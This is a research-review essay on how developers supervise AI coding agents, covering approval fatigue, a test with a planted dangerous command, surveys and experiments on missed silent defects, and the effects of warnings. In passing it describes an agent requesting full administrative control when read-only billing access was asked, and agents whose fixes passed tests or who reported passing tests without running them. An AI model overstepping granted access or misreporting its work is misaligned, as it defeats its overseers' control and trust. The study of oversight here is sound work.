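Developers do this partly because each success makes the next check seem less valuable. Reading a prompt is worth the time if p × s × L is greater than c, where p is the chance that the command is harmful, s is the chance that reading it would reveal this, L is the time lost if it runs, and c is the time it takes to read. Suppose a developer thinks that 1 command in 1,000 is harmful, that reading would catch 80% of harmful commands, and that the damage from each would take 10 hours to repair. Reading a prompt then saves an average of 0.001 × 0.8 × 600 minutes, or about 29 seconds, so it is worth spending 10 seconds on. If the developer decides after a few weeks without problems that only 1 command in 10,000 is harmful, the average saving falls to about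 3 seconds, and reading no longer seems worthwhile.

A developer's estimate of the risk that a command is harmful can fall faster than the evidence justifies. If 1 command in 200 were harmful, the developer would see 50 harmless commands in a row 78% of the time. Fifty harmless commands are therefore weak evidence against a rare danger, but they are more than enough for the developer to form a habit of approving commands without reading them.

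Developers' attention also shifts to other tasks. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found in their research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. A developer who answers email while an agent works, or who supervises several agents, is in this position.

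Errors are also easier to miss when they are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarizes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searching for a target missed 7% of targets when half of the trials contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Training doesn't prevent this. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of the same effect in radiologists and airport screeners.

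In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis of 29 publications, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) explain that people miss more targets when targets are rare mainly because their response bias shifts towards reporting nothing, not because they become less able to detect targets. In several experiments they describe, this shift appeared only when people learned whether their answers were right. Developers get lopsided feedback. Nothing bad happens when they approve a harmless command, which seems to confirm the decision, but they may also see nothing bad after approving a command that quietly leaks a password, and draw the same conclusion.

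These experiments used pictures. Shell commands add another problem, because a developer can look straight at one and not understand what it does. Wolfe and colleagues found that a short block of searches with frequent targets and feedback made people more willing to report targets afterwards. A company could try a similar remedy by planting fake dangerous commands among the real ones. But Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a system's failures, because operators would then stop trusting it.

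### When skipping a check is reasonable

Some developers skip checks because they have reasonably judged that little is at stake. If a command only lists the files in a folder, the potential loss (L) is close to zero and reading the prompt is a waste of time. If a command could destroy a live database, with a loss of 1,000 hours of work, reading the prompt saves an average of almost 5 minutes even when only 1 such command in 10,000 is harmful. A developer who weighs the stakes will skip the first prompt and read the second, while a complacent developer will skip both, even though they would have judged the second worth reading if they had thought about it.

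A developer has to look at a prompt to know which kind it is. To avoid this, developers can write rules in advance that let the agent run certain commands without asking. A rule that covers only the project's test suite is a reasoned decision, but many rules are much broader. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule for shell commands by June 2026. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43% let the agent run anything through a programming language such as Python, which is nearly equivalent. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

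Whether these choices are reckless depends on where the agent is working. An agent in an isolated copy of a project, with no passwords and no connection to live systems, can do little damage. Anthropic's figures do not separate these cases from cases where the agent had access to something valuable.

### The test with a planted command

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to see how people respond to a dangerous prompt. The testers did coding work in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing harmful could run.

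143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The decline fits the theory of complacency, but about 83% of testers approved the command even early on, before a long run of harmless prompts in that session could have dulled their attention. Some may have brought the habit from their own work, and others may not have understood the command or may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could matter. If so, reducing the number of prompts would help less than the decline implies, because most testers would still have approved the command even if they had all stayed as alert as they were early on.

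The decline may also have causes other than fatigue. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so the group that saw 50 or more may have included more people who were careless from the start. Anthropic does not report whether it randomized the position of the dangerous prompt. It also doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands, so the result can't separate the ability to spot dangerous commands from a general tendency to refuse. A tester who refused one prompt in seven at random would have caught about as many dangerous commands.

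The testers may have been less careful than developers at work because they had no code of their own to protect, or more careful because they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it published the study to support replacing most permission prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Willison (2026), an independent developer, agreed in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that "confirmation fatigue is real", but wanted more independent confirmation of the company's claims that the new system resists attacks.

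These are good reasons to doubt the exact figure, but weaker reasons to doubt that people approve dangerous commands. Even if developers at work were three times as likely to refuse, they would still approve most dangerous commands.

### Why people reject plans but approve commands

Claude Code can also present a plan and wait for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinize plans more closely.

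That is probably true, but the two rates don't prove it. Plans may deserve rejection more often than commands, since an agent can easily misjudge what someone wants from a short request, while most of its individual commands are routine. Someone who rejects a plan may also have changed their mind after seeing it written out, rather than found a mistake.

A plan is easier to judge than a command. It is usually in ordinary language, it arrives before the work begins, and the developer can compare it with what they asked for. To judge a command, they have to work out how it fits into a task whose details they have left to the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Each user message led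 to about 10 actions on average. Developers who get a permission prompt therefore have to judge the kind of decision they have mostly delegated.

People also often object to what an agent has done. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' coding sessions, found that people pushed back after about 46% of their prompts to Claude Code. Few of them were probably indifferent to the agent's work, even if they barely read the permission prompts.

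This is a reason to ask developers to review larger, more meaningful units of work, such as a plan or a set of related changes. But a command used to carry out a sound plan can still be unsafe. In one case inside Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. A plan to "set up billing access" would have sounded fine, because the danger was visible only in the command. Developers who review plans therefore still need some protection against individual actions that go beyond them.

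### Wanting approval and using it

Most developers say they want AI to need their approval. For *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues asked 448 developers at Microsoft where they did and didn't want AI in their work over the next one to three years. They sorted 1,535 answers by the most autonomy each would allow. In 74% of the answers, the most AI could do was produce work that a developer then had to approve. Another 10% let AI act unless the developer stopped it, and 16% let it act with little or no human involvement.

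The developers kept the most control over design, planning, mentoring and communication, and the least over testing and other quality work. They also kept more control over tasks they identified with. Those who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work at all. Those who found a task more demanding were more willing to let AI make decisions without their approval. This is a little worrying, because developers may also find it harder to spot mistakes in demanding work.

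These answers describe what developers would accept, and required approval protects them only if they look at what they approve. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents about what they do in practice. The most common safeguard, used by 63%, was requiring approval or a warning before risky actions. Yet 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For each type, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools, so the developers took some account of the stakes.

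Developers who reviewed code carefully did not show the same care with actions. Among the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Wu and colleagues point out that the two tasks differ. A code reviewer examines something that already exists and can return to it later, whereas a person approving an action has to predict its effect, often in the middle of other work. That effect may never appear in the code. For example, a command can expose a password without changing any files.

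The one partial exception was developers who inspected diffs, which show changes line by line. They less often approved four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands, without close review. This may be because a diff gives them something concrete to check, or because people who read diffs are more careful in general.

Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and Wu and colleagues found no sign that they used more safeguards to compensate. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in how much autonomy an agent got, while the type of work explained only 2%. In the Microsoft answers, too, the type of task and the other measured factors left much of the variation among individuals unexplained. If developers set autonomy mainly by the risks of each task, we would expect the type of task to matter more.

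The survey relied on self-reports, and "without close review" covers sensible shortcuts as well as careless ones. Wu and colleagues also did not ask about rules that approve commands in advance, so some respondents may have seen prompts only for commands their rules didn't cover.

### Do experienced users watch instead?

Approving every action is only one way to supervise an agent. A developer can also let it work and step in when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used records from Claude Code to see how people's methods change with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is the work the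 agent does before it stops or the user steps in.)

Experienced users approve more actions automatically, but they also interrupt more often. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to monitoring the work and intervening when necessary. On this view, much of the apparent complacency is a different way of supervising. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers likewise said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed.

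The evidence for active monitoring is weaker than the doubling of automatic approval might suggest. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Even after a rise from 5% to 9%, users don't interrupt about 91% of turns. Interruptions would also probably increase somewhat without any extra vigilance, because users who have turned prompts off can no longer stop the agent by refusing one and have to interrupt it instead. And people who reach 750 sessions within a few months are unusually heavy users, who may have worked differently from the start.

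Many interruptions also have nothing to do with catching errors. When Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 of them, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% occurred because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, the user had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. In Wu and colleagues' survey, the most common reason developers gave for stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%). Only 34% said they did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

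Interruption works much better against slow mistakes than against quick, irreversible ones. An agent that has misread a request may spend ten minutes building the wrong thing, which gives an attentive developer time to notice, but a command that deletes a database can finish in a second. Anthropic judged that only 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled from its wider business customers were irreversible. But approval beforehand matters most for these actions, and a developer who only watches the agent has little protection against them.

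### Can someone distrust an agent and still approve by habit?

A developer can distrust an agent and approve its next command without contradicting themselves. Suppose again that 1 command in 1,000 is harmful, and that an agent runs 1,000 commands in a week. The chance that at least one is harmful is about 63%, so the developer is right to distrust the agent over the week while expecting any particular command to be harmless. Each approval prompt covers only the next command, and a general belief that agents make mistakes gives the developer no reason to stop at that one.

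Habit makes developers' beliefs about the agent matter even less. The operators Bainbridge described could record a number without noticing what it was, and a developer can presumably click through a prompt without considering what they think of the agent. In the 1993 experiment that Lee and See describe, attitudes also predicted vigilance poorly.

Wu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about coding agents. Of the 147 developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported approving actions without close review more often than others, for six of the seven types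 of action.

The survey suggests that knowing about the risks was not enough to make these developers read the prompts, but it does not show that learning about incidents makes people careless. Developers who give agents more varied and ambitious work may both hear of more problems and face more prompts, and the adjustment would only partly account for this. Some people also tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, although Wu and colleagues found patterns in the answers that make this explanation less likely. Being able to recognize a dangerous command might help more than knowing about the risks, but the survey did not cover whether these developers could do so.

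Beliefs could matter more when a developer decides what an agent is allowed to do. One engineer in the study by Bappy and colleagues had taken away an agent's permission to write files. This restriction keeps working when the developer is tired or busy, because they don't have to remember to be suspicious at each prompt. Choudhuri and colleagues found that developers who were more comfortable with risk would accept more autonomy from AI. But Wu and colleagues found no link between how concerned developers were about various risks and whether they used safeguards such as restricting an agent's access. More than 60% were very or extremely concerned about leaked secrets, excessive permissions and unsafe commands, so there may have been too few unconcerned developers to detect a difference.

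## How well do developers find defects in finished code?

Developers who barely read permission prompts may still review the finished code with care. The hardest errors to catch at that stage are silent defects, which pass the available checks and raise no warning. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to repair a program that ran commands built from user input, which let attackers insert their own commands. The agent limited the length of the input and renamed some variables, but the program still ran commands built from that input. The repair passed its tests because they used only harmless inputs.

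Bai and colleagues confirmed 170 such failures in 1,030 runs of seven agent systems. In nearly half of them, the agent had left out a safeguard the code needed. All seven systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small, now outdated model, so we can infer little about current agents from the rate. But tests in general have the same problem, because a test covers only the inputs that someone thought to include.

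### An experiment with silent defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether people catch silent defects. The researchers first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, a mix of students and professionals, about times when they had accepted output without checking it closely. Interviewees said they checked less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry or when the tool had done well so far. Some did this deliberately, while others noticed only afterward, as one did when an AI cited an article that didn't exist. People could also keep prompting and approving without thinking about what the agent was producing.

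These are recollections, and people can't report lapses they never noticed. The researchers therefore needed tasks in which they knew where the errors were. They recruited 44 people who knew at least basic Python and analyzed the results of 36, excluding six pilot participants and two whose sessions were incomplete. Each of the 36 did six short tasks, asking a coding agent in each to write one function that met a list of requirements. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and silently wrong in two. In the other two it was obviously wrong, because the supplied checks failed and a comment pointed to the problem.

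Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. The code had to pass the supplied checks before they could submit it, but they couldn't see what the checks tested. The instructions said that the checks covered only basic functionality, so passing them did not guarantee that the code met every requirement or handled every edge case (an unusual input, such as an empty list).

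Participants readily identified the visible failures but fixed only 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a usable outcome. Dissanayake and colleagues do not report how often participants wrongly "fixed" correct code, so the 39% figure does not show how well participants could tell correct code from defective code.

### The billing task

In one task, the function had to calculate each member's total by adding approved charges, subtracting refunds and ignoring cancelled charges. The agent's code had a silent defect because it ignored refunds as well. The table shows what it took to catch this defect, using three possible tests with invented amounts.

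| Test | Correct total | Agent's total | Reveals the defect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $50 charge | $50 | $50 | No |
| A $50 charge and a cancelled $20 charge | $50 | $50 | No |
| A $50 charge and a $50 refund | $0 | $50 | Yes |

The second test sensibly checks a rule in the requirements, but the agent got that rule right. The code gives a wrong answer only when a test includes a refund. The participant then has to notice the error, correct the code and test it again. Someone could also find the defect without running anything, by reading the code and comparing how it handles refunds with the requirements.

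Nine of the 12 people who faced this defect fixed it. Only 1 of 12 fixed the defect in another task, even though participants spent longer on that task than on billing (8.7 minutes on average, compared with 6.1). The function had to merge overlapping classes in the same room. The agent's code used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than", so it also merged classes that did not overlap, such as one from 9 to 10 and another from 10 to 11. Testing with classes that overlap by half an hour would not reveal this, so a tester has to think of trying classes where one starts exactly when the other ends.

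Success on the other four defects ranged from 25% to 50%. The overall figure of 39% therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted and is not an estimate of how many defects developers catch in general.

### Where checking broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues used participants' messages, test runs and edits to reconstruct how far each attempt got. The 43 unresolved defects break down as follows:

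| Where the attempt ended | Unresolved defects |
|---|---|
| The participant ran only the supplied checks | 6 |
| They made only generic checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to "check" the code | 23 |
| They tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| They produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| They recognized the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

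Two thirds of these attempts (29 of 43) ended before the participant had tested any particular requirement. By contrast, in 40 attempts the participant evaluated a specific risk. Thirty-five of those produced evidence that could reveal the defect, and 26 ended with a fix. The remaining two fixes came from inspecting and editing the code directly, although one of them is labeled a generic check in a figure caption. People who test specific risks may already be better programmers, so telling everyone to do it might help less than this contrast suggests.

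The instructions told all participants that the supplied checks were incomplete, and in 65 of the 71 attempts they did something beyond the required check. But the warning did not ensure that they tested the requirements the checks had missed. One participant assumed the code was correct because the checks and test cases had passed. Another noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the code ignored capital letters, tried it and saw the code fail.

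Every participant received the warning, so the experiment can't show whether it helped. The researchers also didn't measure what participants believed about why agents make mistakes. The people who caught defects may have had more accurate beliefs, or they may just have been better at testing code.

After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and in the second round they fixed 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36. They did extra checks in about 91% of attempts in both rounds. The clearest change was that they read the results better. When a check produced evidence of the defect, participants recognized it in 11 of 15 cases in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. One said that failing a task had made them suspect a trap. Everyone received this feedback, so we can't separate its effect from that of practice.

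### Confidence and detection

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. For 34 of the 43 defects they failed to resolve (79%), they chose 4 or 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect (4.30 compared with 4.12 in the first round, and 4.22 compared with 3.94 in the second), so these programmers' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had succeeded.

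Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked would have been more useful. They rated their thoroughness at 4.14 on average when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. Of the 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other, 10 rated themselves higher on the one they caught. But people who generally rated themselves as thorough did not check more than those who gave lower ratings. The question is therefore useful for comparing one person's tasks, but not for comparing different people.

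Tasks in which participants fixed the defect took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 minutes for the others. The longer time includes repairing the code and testing the repair, so it does not show that people should slow down. Participants who fixed a defect also spent more of the task not typing (62%, compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading and thinking. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably predict whether someone would catch a defect.

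A similar gap between confidence and accuracy appears with much smaller pieces of code. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result and raises an error if it isn't. Participants accepted 74% of the valid assertions but rejected only 49% of the faulty ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

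Because this experiment included valid assertions, it also shows how often people raised false alarms. Participants rejected 49% of the faulty assertions and 26% of the valid ones, so they could partly tell them apart but leaned toward accepting. In one example, a function returned the elements two lists had in common, without duplicates. The faulty assertion looked plausible but failed if a shared element appeared twice in the first list. Only 10% of participants recognized that it was wrong, while 92% recognized that the valid version was right.

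Written explanations of the assertions did not improve accuracy overall. When an explanation left out part of what the assertion required, people were less accurate than when the explanation was exact, and more confident than when they had no explanation. Kim and colleagues' participants likewise found wrong answers more convincing when they came with an explanation.

### The effect of a visible failure

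Several people in Dissanayake and colleagues' study said that an obvious error made them check later work more carefully. The order of the tasks allowed a limited test of this. When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11 (9.1%). The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.046) and remained so after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. The researchers suggest that a failure briefly prompts closer checking, and that a single success may end it.

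These groups are very small. The 11 tasks came from just six people, and two more fixes would have tripled their success rate from 9% to 27%. Participants caught about 40% of silent defects whether the defect came before or after a visible failure. If a failure made people more alert and the alertness then wore off, we would expect detection to return to about 40%, not fall to 9%. The low figure is probably partly due to chance or to the particular people and tasks in that group. The increase right after a failure, from about 40% to 50%, is modest.

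If the effect is real, these programmers let the most recent result influence their checking more than the evidence justified. A visible failure is a reason to doubt the agent's later work, and one correct answer does little to weaken that reason.

### Does expertise help?

Participants who rated their Python skills more highly fixed more silent defects. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1%, and even advanced programmers only 57.1%. But there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, each with two silent defects to find. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This is plausible, because finding a defect requires some idea of what could go wrong in the code, and someone can delegate work to agents for months without learning this.

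The less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident. This matters more as agents let people produce code they could not have written themselves. In *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025), 20 students worked with both GitHub Copilot and a more independent coding agent. They solved more tasks with the agent and spent about half as much effort, but still had trouble understanding what it produced.

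Other studies give mixed results on expertise. Kaufman and colleagues found no sign that programming experience, Python skill or use of language models predicted accuracy. Their participants judged a single logical statement in an online survey, whereas Dissanayake and colleagues' participants had a whole function that they could run and question.

Studies from before AI assistants also had mixed results on whether experience affects code security. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) recounts an experiment by Naiakshina and colleagues on storing passwords, in which years of Java experience had no significant effect on security. In another study, of 307 users of the code-hosting site GitHub, security differed with experience. Some programmers also understood the security concepts but still wrote insecure code.

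### Earlier experiments on code security

Security flaws are often silent defects, because a program can do everything its user wants and still let an attacker in. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known early experiment. Of the 47 participants, most of them students, 33 had an assistant based on OpenAI's early model Codex and 14 worked without one. The group with the assistant wrote less secure code in four of five tasks. In a database task, for example, 36% of the group with the assistant and 7% of the other group left their code open to SQL injection, in which an attacker hides database commands in ordinary input such as a name.

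The group with the assistant nonetheless rated their answers as more secure, on average, in every task. One participant received code that worked but was insecure, wrote tests that checked only whether it worked, and submitted it when the tests passed.

This experiment is stronger evidence about people's confidence than about the security of their code, because the overall difference in security fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056) after the researchers accounted for participants' backgrounds. Two other early experiments were less alarming. In *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022), 58 students wrote a shopping-list program in C. Students with an assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than students without one, and 63% of the bugs in their programs were in code they had written themselves. In *A User-centered Security Evaluation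 of Copilot* (2023), 25 people each solved one problem with Copilot and another without it. Their code was more secure with Copilot on the harder problem but not on the easier one.

In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested whether telling developers about security would help. They gave 44 professional developers two Java tasks, one with Copilot and one without any AI, and said they would evaluate the code for both correctness and security. In the harder task, 91% of those with Copilot produced working code, compared with 45% of those without it. Yet no program in either condition was fully secure. In the easier task, opening a secure connection to a server, nobody's code checked that the server's name matched its certificate.

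Few of the developers realized this. Only 4 of the 44 disagreed that they had completed the easier task securely, and only 7 disagreed for the harder task. Only two deliberately mentioned security in their prompts to Copilot, while five others copied wording about a secure connection from the instructions. As with Dissanayake and colleagues' warning about the checks, a general reminder did not show people which safeguard was missing.

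Mousavi and colleagues later asked Copilot, in 38 of the saved conversations, to improve the code using security best practices. Copilot corrected 13 of 14 cases in which the code used an outdated security protocol or failed to specify a version. But it added the missing name check in only 42% of cases, and did not mention several of the flaws in the harder task. The study's version of Copilot ran on GPT-4o, which is now well behind the best models.

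Newer agents do better when they review their own work. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that when current agents were asked to look for bugs in code where they had introduced a vulnerability, they identified it in 69.9% of cases on average. A generic request to check the code is therefore worth making, although it would still miss about three vulnerabilities in ten. Such a request might have worked better with these agents than it did for Dissanayake and colleagues' participants.

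*SWE-chat* reports that in real projects, code changes written almost entirely by agents introduced vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of changes written by people alone, as measured by an automated scanner. People may give agents different kinds of work than they do themselves, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using an agent.

### Developers working on real projects

One of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants said that the laboratory tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem to need as much effort. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) observed more realistic work by 19 professional developers at Microsoft, who used Cursor Agent on 33 unresolved issues in projects to which the developers had already contributed.

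These developers followed the agent's work live for 84% of their prompts and reviewed the line-by-line changes after 67% of the responses that altered code. For 23% of prompts, watching the agent was their only check. Those who tested or debugged the code by hand succeeded on 53% of issues, compared with 60% for those who did not. The comparison covered only 29 issues, and difficult issues probably call for more testing, so the lower success rate doesn't mean that testing is useless.

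A larger limitation is that Kumar and colleagues counted an issue as solved if the developer was satisfied enough to submit the result. By that standard, many laboratory tasks with silent defects would have counted as solved, because participants submitted the faulty code and felt confident about it. The field study therefore shows how often developers looked at the agent's changes, but not how many defects they missed.

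Success in the field study was more clearly associated with how developers divided the work. Developers who gave the agent one step at a time, and moved on only when satisfied, solved 83% of their issues, compared with 38% for those who handed over the whole issue at once. Smaller steps let developers catch mistakes before the agent built on them and left less unfamiliar code to understand at a time.

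## Does general distrust make people better at catching errors?

Developers might respond to defects that pass every check by distrusting everything an agent produces. They might then examine the code more closely, or they might just reject more of it. In most of the relevant experiments, people judged short answers or advice, so the results are only indirect evidence about code review. But they help show which of these reactions a general warning produces.

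### The case for distrusting everything

A manager can teach blanket distrust in one sentence, and a new employee can apply it on the first day without knowing how a model works. It is more likely to stay useful after a model update than a list of known failures is, and it also covers errors that nobody has recorded. In the pull-request case, a developer who distrusted everything might have asked where the agent had sent its changes, while one who had learned only to test claimed bug fixes would have had no particular reason to ask.

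In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), argues that companies should distrust models and treat them like powerful insiders. His reason is that engineers can't trace a model's behavior to a particular piece of code, as they can with ordinary software. Even without malicious intent, anyone with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised by an attacker. The risk of compromise strengthens the case for distrust, because a model's good record is weak evidence of what it will do once an attacker can influence it.

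Nadella thinks the most trustworthy system will be the one that "enables us to trust the model the least", but he does not recommend rejecting more of what models produce. He warns against simply accepting or rejecting a black box's recommendations. Instead, he says companies should limit what each model can reach, keep tamper-proof records that people can read, and never let a model be the only judge of its own work. An authorized person should always be able to stop a model mid-task.

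This is a strong argument for designing systems as if any output could be wrong. But the essay offers no evidence that suspicious people notice more errors when they read a model's output. Microsoft also sells security software, so it has a commercial interest in the advice.

### Calling more output wrong, or looking harder

Suppose a model produces 100 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. A reviewer flags 50% of the wrong outputs and 20% of the right ones, catching 10 errors and raising 16 false alarms. After being told to be more suspicious, the reviewer flags 70% of the wrong outputs. The number of false alarms now depends on whether the reviewer has become better at telling wrong outputs from right ones or is just flagging more outputs overall.

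If the reviewer has only lowered the bar for calling something wrong, we can work out the answer with signal detection theory. The usual version assumes that each output gives the reviewer an impression of how wrong it seems, and that these impressions follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for right outputs and one for wrong ones. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centers of the two curves. We can calculate it by converting both flagging rates to standard scores (z), which give positions on a bell curve:

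d′ = z(0.50) − z(0.20) = 0 − (−0.84) = 0.84

A reviewer with the same sensitivity who flags 70% of the wrong outputs (z = 0.52) will also flag about 38% of the right ones (z = 0.52 − 0.84 = −0.32), which is 30 false alarms.

| Reviewer | Errors caught (of 20) | False alarms (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 10 | 16 |
| Calls more output wrong | 14 | 30 |
| Looks harder and finds better evidence | 14 | 16 |

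A reviewer who calls more output wrong catches 4 more errors but also raises 14 more false alarms, and is no better at telling correct output from incorrect output. The trade is worthwhile only if a missed error does more than 3.5 times as much harm as a false alarm. This would be true if, for example, a missed error wasted a day and a false alarm wasted ten minutes.

Looking harder can add information. If an agent reports that all tests passed, doubting the report tells a developer nothing new, but opening the test log may reveal that the agent never ran the final version. In the table, the reviewer who looks harder catches the same 4 extra errors with no extra false alarms, which raises d′ from 0.84 to about 1.37.

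But effort helps only if it produces relevant evidence. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people who had made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example, accounted for more than half of the unresolved defects.

A study that reports only overall accuracy can miss a change in how readily people call output wrong. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared ways of presenting AI support and found that accuracy was similar, but people needed less evidence to reach a decision when the AI recommended an answer. If general warnings only make people call more output wrong, the warnings should reduce belief in both right and wrong answers.

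### Experiments with warnings

An early experiment contradicts this prediction. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), 419 people in the US each rated the accuracy of 18 answers from GPT-3.5, a model now long outdated. Six answers were genuine, six contained a subtle fabrication and six contained an obvious one. For example, when the question was what color the sun is when seen from space, the genuine answer was white, the subtle fabrication was "a pale violet hue" and the obvious one was neon green. For about half of the participants, every answer came with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts.

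| Type of answer | Average rating without warning (1–5) | Average rating with warning (1–5) | Detected without warning | Detected with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.98 | 4.00 | – | – |
| Subtle fabrication | 3.29 | 3.13 | 25% | 32% |
| Obvious fabrication | 2.56 | 2.30 | 48% | 57% |

The general warning lowered belief in the false answers without changing belief in the genuine ones, so it improved sensitivity even though it didn't indicate which answers were false. Nahar and colleagues take this as evidence against the worry that warnings produce blind skepticism.

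Their participants may have had an advantage that many users lack, because the questions covered general knowledge. Someone who half remembers that the sun looks white from space can check the answer against that memory, and a warning could prompt them to do so. A warning would do less for a developer reading an agent's account of work they did not watch. Nahar and colleagues similarly note that motivation can't improve detection in people who lack the necessary ability or knowledge.

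The improvement was also modest. People who saw the warning still missed about two thirds of the subtle fabrications, and they were as willing to like or share false answers as people who hadn't seen it. Two thirds of the answers were false, so the warning was, if anything, an understatement. A user who sees the same warning above hundreds of correct answers might react differently.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared a similar disclaimer with two more elaborate measures. They gave 400 people two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and asked them to estimate the contents of jars shown in two photographs. Participants answered each question first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that it was right about half the time on the logic questions.

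Some participants saw the advice with a reminder to verify it and adapt it to their problem. Others saw it with the model's uncertain words highlighted in red, or saw the reasoning without a stated answer. The table shows how often people switched to the model's answer on the logic questions when it differed from their own.

| Form of the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Gap (percentage points) |
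|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 37% | 21 |

Leaving out the answer and highlighting both made people follow wrong advice less. They also seemed to make people follow right advice less, but the drop was not statistically significant. Only the reminder significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice that people followed (p = 0.04).

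None of the three measures improved this ratio for the jar estimates. When Bo and colleagues counted only people who adopted the model's estimate almost completely, the reminder cut adoption of bad estimates from 32% to 21%. Adoption of good estimates also fell, from 47% to 39%. That drop could be chance, but it is what we would expect if people had just become less willing to follow the model. The success on the logic questions could also be chance, since it was one significant result among several comparisons and rested on two questions.

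If the reminder did help, it was probably not because people worked much longer, since it added the least time of the three measures. It may have helped because "remember to verify this" was an instruction to check the answer, whereas someone who read "this may be wrong" could just as easily reject the answer unread. But the warning in the earlier experiment contained no instruction and still helped, so the wording can't be the whole explanation.

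The public prefers instructions to general warnings. Kelley and colleagues asked survey respondents to highlight the words they liked or disliked in sample notices about AI. People who liked "Verify the results" outnumbered those who disliked it by four to one, whereas statements that AI can make mistakes or be inaccurate consistently did worse. Most respondents already knew that AI makes mistakes, so they learned nothing new from those statements. But the warning that improved detection in 2024 was the kind of vague statement these respondents disliked, so their preferences don't establish which notice works better.

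### Rejecting advice that was right

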